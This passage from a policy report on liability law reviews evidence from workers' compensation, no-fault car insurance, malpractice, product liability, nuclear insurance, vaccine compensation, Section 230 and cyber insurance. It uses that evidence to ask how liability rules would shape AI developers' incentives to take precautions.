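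In half the sessions the potential victim had 50 tokens, more than the first student could ever repay. This did not make students less careful, but it was a mild test of the judgment-proof problem because every student still had at least 35 tokens to lose. The theory also predicted no change, since with these odds the precaution is worth a token to a student who has at least 25 tokens under strict liability, or at least 20 under negligence. Ramakrishnan's developer, with $5 billion in assets and a possible harm of $200 billion, could pay for only 2.5% of the damage. In another experiment, *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, two firms that jointly caused harm did invest too little when they could not pay their shares. Which way of dividing liability worked better depended on the firms' relative solvency, and the same could be true of a developer and a deployer.

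Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, had earlier found that negligence and strict liability were not equivalent. According to Angelova and colleagues, students in that experiment met the negligence standard steadily over 35 rounds, provided it was not set far above the best level of care. Under strict liability, they spent too much on care in the early rounds and too little in the final ones. They could choose among many levels of care, whereas the Jena students could only choose yes or no. A negligence standard may have helped them by giving them a level to aim for. Companies can hire people to work out the best level of care, but an AI developer that has gone years without a serious accident might still start to spend too little on it, as the students did under strict liability.

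Liability may also affect people's sense of what they owe to others. *Law and Norms* reports an experiment in which a liability rule made people give more weight to losses they would not have to compensate. The effect occurred even when the rule was too weak to deter a selfish person, and there was some evidence that it was larger under strict liability.

The Jena experiment left out the two main reasons economists expect strict liability and negligence to have different effects. Students could not stop the risky activity, so the experiment could not test whether strict liability leads to less of it. The experiment also applied the negligence rule perfectly, because the computer could always detect whether a student had taken the precaution, while a court often cannot tell whether a developer studied its model properly.

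The students also differed from companies in ways that make the size of the effect an unreliable guide to how companies would respond. They knew the exact odds and spent small amounts of their own money to protect someone in the same room. They learned only at the end of each set of rounds whether they were the company or the victim, which may have made them more considerate. A developer knows from the start that it is the company, and its managers mostly spend other people's money to protect strangers. It could therefore take fewer voluntary precautions than the students did and respond more strongly to liability.

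### Paying injured workers regardless of fault

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 US states adopted workers' compensation, under which an employer or its insurer pays for injuries at work regardless of fault. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, report that most families had received little before then. An injured worker had to prove that his employer was negligent, and he could still lose if he had accepted the risk, if a fellow worker had caused the accident or if his own carelessness had contributed to it.

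Before workers' compensation, the families of workers killed on the job received about half a year's earnings on average, counting those who got nothing. Under New Jersey's 1911 workers' compensation law, payments to a typical family were worth about two and a half years' earnings. Workers' compensation replaced at most two-thirds of lost wages, but it covered so many more people that total payments for accidents rose by 75% to 200%. The reform resembled strict liability with a limit on damages, one of the designs compared earlier. It gave employers more reason to prevent accidents as long as safer employers paid lower insurance premiums, which they did to some extent.

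Factory deaths seem to have fallen after states adopted workers' compensation. James Chelius (1976) used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found fewer deaths from machinery accidents after the change. David Buffum reanalysed the data in 1992 and reproduced the result with Chelius's method, but other reasonable methods gave smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

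Price Fishback's 1987 study of the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 found that death rates in coal mines were 28% higher under workers' compensation. They were 20% higher under employers' liability laws, which kept the fault system but removed some of employers' defences. The study took account of mining regulations, coal prices, machinery and strikes. Buffum used a slightly different sample and found increases of 19% and 25%. Better reporting of deaths might explain part of the rise, although a death is much harder to leave out of the records than a minor injury.

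Fishback and Kantor explain the difference between mines and factories by the cost of supervision. Mining companies paid many miners by the ton, so a miner could earn more by loading coal before propping up the roof. Under the old rules, he knew his family would probably get little if the roof fell. Workers' compensation reduced that worry. To stop him taking the risk, the company would have needed supervisors constantly walking between remote parts of the mine, and it was cheaper to pay for the extra accidents. A factory foreman could see sixty workers in two hours, but a mine foreman needed a day. Factory owners could also put guards on machines, which protected workers whether or not they were careful.

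An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers is more like the factory owner, because it can add a safeguard for every user at once. A developer that has published its model's weights is more like the mine owner, because it has no cheap way to supervise users. But the miner mainly risked his own life, for higher pay, whereas a stranger defrauded by someone else's AI agent gained nothing from the risk.

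The mines also show a weakness of basing premiums on inspections. Insurers and state funds charged mines less if they looked safer, so companies added first-aid teams and more safety training. Their premiums fell, but the industry's death rate rose. Fishback and Kantor conclude that these efforts were either cosmetic or too small to offset the miners' risk-taking.

Later statistics on deaths are more favorable to workers' compensation. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new government data on deaths at work. They estimated that the death rate would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation, and concluded that employers' incentive to avoid higher premiums outweighed any tendency of workers to be less careful. Every state had workers' compensation by 1982, so the estimate is based on differences in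 how generous the benefits were, not on observations of a state that had abolished it.

According to Fishback and Kantor, most modern studies find that higher benefits increase the number of non-fatal injuries. This may be because workers report more of their injuries or exaggerate them when payments are larger, rather than because workplaces become more dangerous. Experience rating should reduce the increase. In the model in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, higher benefits raise injury rates less at companies whose premiums depend more on their own record. These tend to be large companies, because small ones have too few accidents for an insurer to judge them by.

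### Paying injured drivers regardless of fault

No-fault motor insurance also pays victims automatically, but it changes who bears the cost. Under ordinary tort law, a careless driver or his insurer pays the people he injures. Under no-fault, each driver's own insurer pays his medical bills and lost wages, and he cannot sue the other driver unless his injuries are serious enough. Massachusetts introduced the first American scheme in 1971, and by 1975 sixteen states had one.

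In no-fault states, 70% of accident victims could not bring a tort claim, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The share ranged from 48% in Massachusetts to 79% in Hawaii.

*The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) studied fatal accident rates in every state from 1968 to 1994 and found that they were significantly higher under no-fault. An earlier version, which covered 1982 to 1994, estimated the difference at 5.5% to 9.9%.

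That estimate depends heavily on adjustments. In the unadjusted figures, no-fault states had about 15% fewer deaths per mile driven. But the other states had more speeding, more drinking, more driving on dangerous rural roads and poorer emergency services. Cummins and colleagues adjusted for these differences, and for the possibility that states with many accidents were more likely to adopt no-fault. No-fault appeared to increase deaths only after these adjustments.

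Earlier researchers had disagreed about how no-fault insurance affects traffic deaths. Elisabeth Landes reported in 1982 that it increased them, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Two other studies found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia (2003) pointed out in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* that most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, so all of these studies had failed to separate the effects of the two reforms.

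To separate the effect of no-fault laws from that of compulsory insurance, Cohen and Dehejia used data from 1970 to 1998 to compare no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but kept ordinary tort law. They estimated that no-fault increased traffic deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 people a year if applied nationwide. (NBER's summary of the study, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts the increase at about 10%.) Deaths were also higher where the law set a higher threshold for suing. When they looked only at the four years around each change in the law, the estimate was smaller and could have been due to chance.

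*Three Essays on Insurance* (Ghazal, 2008) found a similar pattern in Canada. It compared four provinces that had switched to no-fault with three that had not, and the switch was associated with about 5% more fatal accidents. The increase was 6.29% in Quebec and Manitoba, which do not allow injured people to sue no matter how severe their injuries are, and 4.11% in Saskatchewan, which allows suits above a threshold. Ontario, which also allows suits for severe injuries, had no significant change. Seven provinces are a small sample, but the effect was largest where the law removed the most liability.

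Cohen and Dehejia also estimated the effect of insurance itself. Compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. If the laws affected traffic deaths only by changing how many people had insurance, deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point of drivers who became insured. The laws had no clear effect on total deaths, perhaps because the drivers who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and drove more carefully.

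This is a reason for caution about proposals to make AI developers buy insurance. Compulsory insurance worked better for the Texas drillers described earlier, but insurers know much more about a driller's safety record than about how a particular person drives.

### Why automatic compensation saved some lives and cost others

Workers' compensation and no-fault car insurance both compensated victims without proof of fault, but workers' compensation raised what employers paid for accidents, while no-fault insurance reduced what careless drivers paid. Compensating victims without proof of fault therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the people who cause accidents become more careful.

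Before workers' compensation, a precaution that prevented one death saved an employer about half a year of the worker's wages on average. Under a scheme like New Jersey's, the same precaution saved about two and a half years' wages if the premium fully reflected the employer's record. No-fault insurance, by contrast, weakened a driver's incentive to take care. If he injured someone in a no-fault state and the injury was below the threshold, the victim's insurer paid, so driving more carefully saved him and his insurer nothing on that claim. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Cummins and colleagues suggested keeping no-fault but having insurers charge drivers with bad records much higher premiums, which would restore some of the lost incentive.

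A compensation fund that replaced lawsuits over AI would resemble no-fault motor insurance if its levy were flat, and workers' compensation if its levy were experience rated. As in the coal mines, even experience rating would not be enough if users controlled the danger and the developer could not supervise them cheaply.

Drivers have strong reasons to be careful whatever the liability rule, because a reckless driver may die in the crash, lose his licence or go to prison. Even so, removing part of their liability seems to have made a measurable difference. The managers of an AI company rarely face any physical danger from its products, so liability may matter more to them. The comparison is imperfect, however, because no-fault affected millions of people making quick decisions on the road, while an AI developer makes a small number of deliberate decisions, with lawyers and public attention.

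### Malpractice suits and the quality of medical care

Medical malpractice is the most thoroughly studied form of fault-based liability. Doctors are liable if their treatment falls below a professional standard and harms a patient. Many US states have limited this liability, for example by capping damages for pain and suffering. Researchers have been able to use these limits to test whether care gets worse when doctors and hospitals face less liability.

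Studies of medical malpractice have usually found no change in the quality of care when liability rules changed. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. It found no evidence that liability affected how often patients had avoidable hospital stays or had to be readmitted. Another 12 studies used measures such as patient satisfaction and whether doctors followed recommended procedures. Seven of them found no association with liability, and five found one in some of their analyses.

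*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, argued that the review's method may have hidden real effects. The review combined subtle changes in state law with very different measures of liability, such as the number of claims and the price of insurance. Doctors often don't fully understand the law and don't react to actual differences in their exposure, so a small legal change is unlikely to affect what they do.

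Malpractice law is also poor at identifying bad care. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* reports that injuries are common but patients seldom bring claims for them, and that many invalid claims succeed. The size of a payment may depend on the severity of the injury rather than the quality of the care. Insurance covers most of what a doctor would otherwise pay. The finding that malpractice law has little effect therefore does not show that the same would be true of a rule that reliably made careless parties pay.

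Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied a case of complete immunity from liability. Active-duty American soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but family members treated in the same hospitals could. Both groups could sue over treatment in civilian hospitals. They compared the two groups, including when the closure of some military hospitals forced patients to go elsewhere. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

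Some of the care that liability encouraged seems to have protected doctors more than patients. A developer worried about negligence suits might likewise add warnings that do little for users and run extra tests because they look good in court. But military hospitals have their own discipline and supervision, and a study of this kind can miss errors that are rare or don't appear in hospital records.

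In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) studied both the clinical standard the law set for doctors and how much doctors might have to pay in damages. They found evidence that treatment may improve when a state starts to hold doctors to a higher standard, but no evidence that treatment got worse after states capped damages or relaxed the standard. Doctors who have learned a better way of treating patients may keep using it.

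Courts could raise the standard of care more easily for routine AI safety tests than for research into why a model deceives people. Where the standard is unclear, changing the damages might have as little effect as the caps on malpractice damages did.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that weaker liability led to worse care. They compared five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. They measured safety by preventable events in hospital, such as infections and injuries during surgery. These events gradually became more common in the five states after the caps.

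The gradual change is one reason to take the result seriously. After a legislature caps damages, hospitals may invest less in training and new procedures over several years rather than cut safety staff immediately. A study that looks only at the first year or two, or at broad outcomes such as deaths, could easily miss this. However, five states are not many, and a slow change gives other differences between states more time to affect the results. Caps also don't isolate doctors' incentives, because a hospital may respond to lower damages even if its doctors do not.

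If Zabinski and Black are right, an AI developer might first respond to weaker liability by shrinking its safety team or investing less in monitoring tools, rather than by changing how it treats its current model. The harm would appear some years later. AI companies replace their models so often that researchers might struggle to trace the harm to the change in the law.

### When makers and suppliers of products face less or more liability

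Aircraft makers, like AI developers and unlike doctors and drivers, are companies that make a product. In 1994, Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely after planes passed that age and the makers' liability ended. Pilots and owners also seemed to take more care, which fits the theory that people are more careful when they cannot expect compensation.

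The study provides very little evidence on whether liability makes manufacturers more careful. They had designed and built those planes at least 18 years earlier, so the end of their liability could not have changed the original design. It could only change what owners did, and owners have a great deal of control over maintenance and whether to fly in bad weather. Researchers would have to follow planes designed after 1994 for decades to learn how liability affects manufacturers.

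An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually keep changing it after release. Ending liability for older models could make users more careful, but it could also weaken the developer's incentive to monitor and repair those models. The aircraft result is most relevant to professional users who can check a system's work, such as the doctors and engineers in the economic model of De Chiara and colleagues. It is least relevant to strangers harmed by a system, because many of the people who die in small aircraft are the pilots themselves or passengers who chose to fly with them.

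Lawsuits may also change what a manufacturer does by revealing a defect, as in the car recalls that Conor Dwyer Reynolds studied in 2016. A recall benefits every owner of the car, including those who never sued. It is hard to know how many of these defects regulators would have found anyway. Car safety law also lets a federal agency order a recall, so what a plaintiff finds can quickly reach someone able to act on it.

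Liability can drive a supplier out of a market. In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek used a DuPont material in jaw implants, many of which failed. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of these cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from selling the material to Vitek. Mass litigation over silicone breast implants then increased the legal risk for other suppliers. Several large chemical companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants, a business that brought in only a tiny part of their revenue.

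Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used patents to measure how the risk of liability suits against suppliers of implant materials affected innovation. Patenting of medical implants fell sharply compared with patenting of other medical technologies. They found no significant change in the suppliers' own patenting of polymers, the group of materials involved. Most of the lost innovation was among the companies that depended on the suppliers, even though the liability fell on the suppliers. In 1998, Congress protected the suppliers from most of these suits.

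A company that develops a general-purpose AI model could respond like the chemical companies. If a small medical start-up builds a product on the model and cannot pay for the harm it does, victims will look for a richer defendant, such as the developer. The developer might then forbid medical uses, especially if they bring in little money. This would constrain how the model is used, but the developer would learn nothing about why it gives bad advice. Whether the ban protected patients would depend on what they used instead.

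The comparison is weaker where the developer has more control than DuPont did. DuPont supplied a standard material and had little influence over the design of a jaw implant, while a developer largely determines through training how a medical chatbot behaves. A developer that sells mainly AI models also cannot leave its largest markets as cheaply as DuPont could stop supplying implant makers.

Patents also provide some of the little evidence on whether liability encourages research. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that states' limits on the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with less patenting of medical devices. The fall was largest in the fields of medicine where malpractice claims were most common. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for devices that reduce the risk of injury, which gives inventors more reason to develop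 them. Stronger liability for AI deployers could create a similar market for monitoring tools and safer models. But while hospitals can often compare a new device with an old one in a clinical trial, deployers have no equally good way to judge whether a developer understands its model.

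## Histories of nuclear power, vaccines, online platforms and cyber insurance

Nuclear operators, vaccine makers, online platforms and companies with cyber insurance faced very different liability rules, and different people ended up watching the risk in each case. A history follows a whole industry, while statistical studies try to isolate one change in the law, so a history can show who monitored a danger, why they did it and what changed after an accident. It can also disprove a sweeping claim, such as that companies will never inspect one another. But liability, regulation, insurance and public opinion tend to change together, so a single history can suggest what effect liability had but can't measure it.

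### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants if a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. As the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains, the plant's operator bears all the liability for nuclear harm to the public, even if the reactor's designer or a supplier caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that it was careless.

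Compensation for a nuclear accident in the United States comes from two layers of insurance. Each site must carry $500 million of cover, the most that insurers will sell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest equally, up to $165.9 million per reactor. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. The two layers provide about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor, which is the limit of the industry's liability.

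| Harm to the public from an accident at one reactor | Operator's insurer pays | Owners pay for each of the 95 reactors | Left for Congress to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | $0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | about $33.7 billion |

The cap is low compared with the damage from the worst accidents. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

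An operator whose reactor fails pays the same charge per reactor as every other operator. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one in a thousand, reducing expected harm by $10 million a year. A company with one reactor saves $100,000 a year in expected charges and, if its premium fully reflects the improvement, another $500,000, for a total of 6% of the benefit. The reactor's designer, whose position resembles that of an AI developer selling its model to deployers, owes the public nothing. It has a reason to make the reactor safer only if operators or regulators demand it.

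An operator can lose much more from damage to its own plant than from liability claims. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the staff misread what was happening, and about half of a reactor's core melted. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which was within the $140 million of cover available, so no other operator had to contribute. Cleaning up the reactor, which had been in commercial service for only three months, cost about $1 billion. The undamaged reactor next to it did not restart until 1985.

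A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island. Before the end of 1979, the companies that operated nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other operators. The team watches people work and grades the plant, and INPO shows the grades to the industry's chief executives.

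Rees (1994) drew on well over 100 interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*. He found appalling safety practices before the accident and credited INPO with much of the improvement afterwards. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

Liability probably explains little of why nuclear plant operators began inspecting one another. A 1975 law had already made them liable for a share of the cost of one another's accidents, but the charge was then at most $5 million per reactor, and the inspections started only after an accident had ruined a plant.

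The regulator had more influence because it could close a plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its managers to change. After the shutdown, INPO pressed the company's board for new leadership, and the top executives left.

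Historians and campaigners disagree about how well the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did its job. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* partly credits the Commission's reforms between 1979 and 1985 with making nuclear power relatively safe. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) disputes that the Commission's oversight improved, pointing to high-priority safety issues that went unresolved for nearly 20 years. Both could be partly right, since a regulator that is slow to fix problems can still frighten operators by closing a plant.

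Insurers also monitored the plants. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, inspects sites and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. Its ratings tend to agree with the assessments of INPO and the Commission. A 1981 study found that premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of what had happened found the insurers' figure more accurate. A separate mutual insurer covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires operators to belong to INPO and factors INPO's grades into its premiums, so operators with better grades pay less.

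INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Commission to withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had asked for them. Operators can admit problems more safely because plaintiffs and journalists cannot easily get the reports. But outsiders have to trust INPO and the Commission to act on what they learn.

AI developers would find this arrangement harder to copy. They compete directly, whereas most American electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so an operator lost no customers by showing another company's engineers around. INPO's inspectors could also compare a plant's training, procedures and maintenance with fairly settled ideas of good practice. Their work resembled checking how well an AI developer monitors and constrains its systems. Physicists already understood why reactors behave as they do, so the inspectors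 did not have to work that out.

### Vaccines

In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a child who caught polio soon after receiving a polio vaccine. The judges reasoned that the manufacturer, not the victim, should bear such a loss even if nobody was at fault. In 1982 a television documentary alleged that the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, could cause devastating injuries. Lawsuits over vaccine injuries rose from 24 in 1980 to 144 in 1985, according to *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (Engstrom, 2015). The president of one manufacturer, Lederle, told Congress that plaintiffs were demanding 200 times what the company earned from DTP in a year.

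The wholesale price of the DTP vaccine rose by more than 6,000% between 1970 and 1987, and by 1986 only two of its eight manufacturers remained. In December 1984 the government asked doctors to postpone older children's booster shots so that infants would have enough. Some plaintiffs' lawyers suspected the manufacturers of staging the shortage to win protection from Congress. A manufacturer that left the market could harm society far more than it harmed itself, because vaccines also protect people who never buy them.

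Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up a no-fault compensation programme. An injured person must first bring a claim against the government, instead of the manufacturer, before a special tribunal. She only has to show that the vaccine caused her injury. The tribunal presumes this if the injury is in an official table and began within the period listed there. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death.

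A claimant who dislikes the result can still sue the manufacturer, but the Act leaves her few grounds for doing so. Courts must presume that a warning was adequate if it met federal standards, and they can award punitive damages only for fraud or other serious wrongdoing. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act also bars every claim that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

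A tax on vaccines pays for the programme. Congress first set a different rate for each type, including $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 29 cents for a dose of polio vaccine. In 1997 it replaced these with a flat rate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* describes this rate as 75 cents per dose, with a vaccine against three diseases counting as three doses. Neither version charged a manufacturer less if its vaccine was safer than a competitor's. A manufacturer that prevents injuries therefore saves nothing in tax, less than the tenth that a developer kept under the equal levies in the earlier example.

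Government agencies therefore do much of the monitoring. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it. The 1986 Act also requires doctors and manufacturers to report certain injuries, and since 1990 federal health agencies have collected these reports in a single database. In 1998 the FDA approved a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999 the database contained 15 reports of vaccinated babies with a dangerous bowel obstruction. The government recommended suspending use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

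Manufacturers also improved their vaccines after the Act limited their liability. During the 1990s they replaced the old DTP vaccine with one that had fewer side effects, relying partly on government-funded trials. In her dissent in *Bruesewitz*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that without design claims, nobody would ensure that manufacturers adopted such improvements. The majority replied that regulators and public research programmes already encouraged them to do so.

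The vaccine supply recovered, and manufacturers introduced several new vaccines for children. Temporary shortages still occurred, often because of production problems. The timing suggests limiting liability helped, but government purchases and recommendations also made the market more attractive.

The programme has been much less successful at resolving claims quickly. Congress gave the tribunal 240 days to decide each claim, but Engstrom reports that it met the deadline for fewer than 5% of them. Claims filed between 1999 and March 2014 took about five and a half years on average, while ordinary tort cases that went to judgment took about two. One couple filed a claim in 1999 over the death of their baby, and the tribunal rejected it in 2010 in a 130-page ruling. Decisions have come faster since 2009, partly because more claims involve minor injuries and more of them settle.

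Results also depended on which official heard the case. A 1999 study of 786 claims found that claimants won 33% of the time before one official and 66% before another, even though the tribunal usually assigns cases at random. Engstrom attributes many of these problems to the difficulty of proving causation, which remains even when claimants don't have to prove fault. An AI compensation fund would have the same difficulty with the suicides and cyberattacks discussed earlier.

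Reiss (2015), in *"A Dose of Reality" Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP*, defends the programme against this criticism. Engstrom concedes that she can rarely show that the programme handles claims worse than courts would handle similar ones. Her evidence gives more reason to doubt that a fund will be quick and consistent than to return to lawsuits.

A flat levy on AI developers would leave even more monitoring undone unless a regulator took it over. No American agency has a statutory duty to approve AI models before release comparable to the FDA's duty to approve vaccines. The case for shielding developers from liability is also weaker if they can pay for the harm out of their earnings, which DTP vaccine manufacturers said they could not do.

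### Online platforms

In October 1994, an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. (Its founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.) Three years earlier, in *Cubby v. CompuServe*, a federal court had compared a service that did not review its content to a bookshop, which is liable for a libel only if it knew or should have known about it. Prodigy, by contrast, tried to keep its discussion boards suitable for families by setting rules for users, blocking offensive words with software and letting board leaders delete posts.

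In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy's control over users' posts made it a publisher, as responsible for those posts as a newspaper is for the letters it prints. The judge thought customers might pay enough for a moderated service to cover the extra liability. But a competitor could avoid that liability by not moderating at all. Vicarious liability can penalize control in the same way.

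Congress removed the penalty in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The section prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of what others post, and protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

Suppose a service's users write 100 false posts a year, each doing $10,000 of harm. Moderators who cost $200,000 a year would remove 80 of the posts before they did any harm. Moderation would therefore reduce the total cost to society from $1 million to $400,000.

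| Rule | Service's cost if it does not moderate | Service's cost if it moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for services that moderate (*Stratton Oakmont*) | $0 | $400,000 |
| No liability for users' posts (Section 230) | $0 | $200,000 |
| Liability for failing to moderate reasonably | $1 million | $200,000 |

Section 230 makes moderation cheaper for the service but gives it no legal reason to start moderating. Only the last rule provides that reason, and it requires courts to decide how much moderation is reasonable.

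Courts have mostly read the protection broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted a man's telephone number in fake advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing, and he received death threats. A federal appeals court held that America Online was not liable, even though the man had told the company about the advertisements. The court reasoned that making services liable for harmful posts they knew about would discourage them from looking for such posts.

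Critics answer that the protection also covers services that ignore serious harm. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man sued a dating app after his former boyfriend used fake profiles on it to send hundreds of strangers to his home and workplace. He said he had complained to the company many times, but the courts dismissed his case. The law professor Danielle Citron and the writer Benjamin Wittes have proposed protecting a service only if it takes reasonable steps against unlawful uses.

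Large platforms still moderate a great deal, because advertisers and many users avoid a service full of abuse. They have less commercial reason to do so when the victim is someone who does not use the service, or when the harmful material attracts more users than it drives away.

Copyright is a useful comparison because Section 230 does not protect platforms from copyright claims. Under a 1998 law, a platform can lose its protection from copyright damages if it fails to remove infringing material after the owner complains. The media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in March 2007, and later that year YouTube introduced software that recognises copyrighted videos. The law did not require this software, and YouTube also wanted deals with media companies, so liability was probably only part of the reason.

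AI developers differ from Prodigy because their models generate the text. Section 230 covers only content that someone else provides, and its two sponsors said in 2023 that it does not protect generative AI. A new safe harbour for AI developers could still repeat Section 230's main weakness if it protected developers equally whether or not they monitored their systems.

### Cyber insurance

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The victims could then sue, and insurers began selling coverage for the cost. By 2015 the average affected company spent about $1.07 million on legal expenses for a data breach, slightly more than it spent on detecting and investigating the breach.

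In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would also make companies more secure, by learning from past claims which protections worked and charging less to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, conclude that this mostly did not happen.

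One reason was a lack of data. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected wave of ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, led insurers to double or triple many premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell secure companies from insecure ones. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, while leaving some old accounts without it. A technical inspection would have found the gap, but Schwarcz and Wolff write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers kept their checks light for fear of losing customers to competitors. Insurers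 based most premiums on revenue and industry, so companies with better security often paid no less.

The threat of lawsuits made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. Insurers provided lawyers to oversee the investigation after an attack, and these lawyers sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs might obtain it. Insurers then lacked the information they needed to work out which safeguards to require. This supports the earlier prediction that liability can discourage honest record-keeping, although here the lawyers who discouraged it were often provided by the insurers themselves.

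Cyber insurers spread some basic precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives them some of the credit for making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff are less impressed. Trout expects more from insurers' requirements and notes that cyber insurers have priced their total losses fairly well.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find AI at least as difficult. Companies can keep many AI incidents secret, and a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI. Experts do not agree on which safeguards work. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. Self-driving cars are an exception, because crashes are visible and common enough for insurers to study. For most other AI risks, Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will help customers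 avoid liability, perhaps by requiring symbolic safeguards, without making the customers' systems much safer. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to an April 2026 news report that Allen cites.

The comparison with cyber insurance fits deployers better than developers, because too many businesses use AI for an insurer to examine each one closely. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an insurer could inspect them all, as American Nuclear Insurers does with reactors. The insurer's inspectors could check a developer's logs, access controls and test results much more easily than its research.

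Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require AI companies to report harms and carry out audits and tests, rather than leave this to insurers. Congress did not pass a general reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, 20 years after California passed its data breach law. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that earlier reporting would have shown which protections worked and made cyber insurance more effective. They accept that regulators, like insurers, will struggle to decide which AI safeguards to require. But a regulator can demand the same information from every company, while an insurer that asks too many questions may lose the customer.

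## What current laws and pending bills reward developers for doing

A law can hold a developer liable because its product was defective, or because the developer was careless, controlled the system, or knew of a danger. The basis for liability affects the incentive to oversee a system, since the same test result may help a developer under one law and hurt it under another. Legal texts show what a developer would gain or lose in court from each kind of oversight, but not whether developers change their oversight in response.

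### The European Union's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The revised directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

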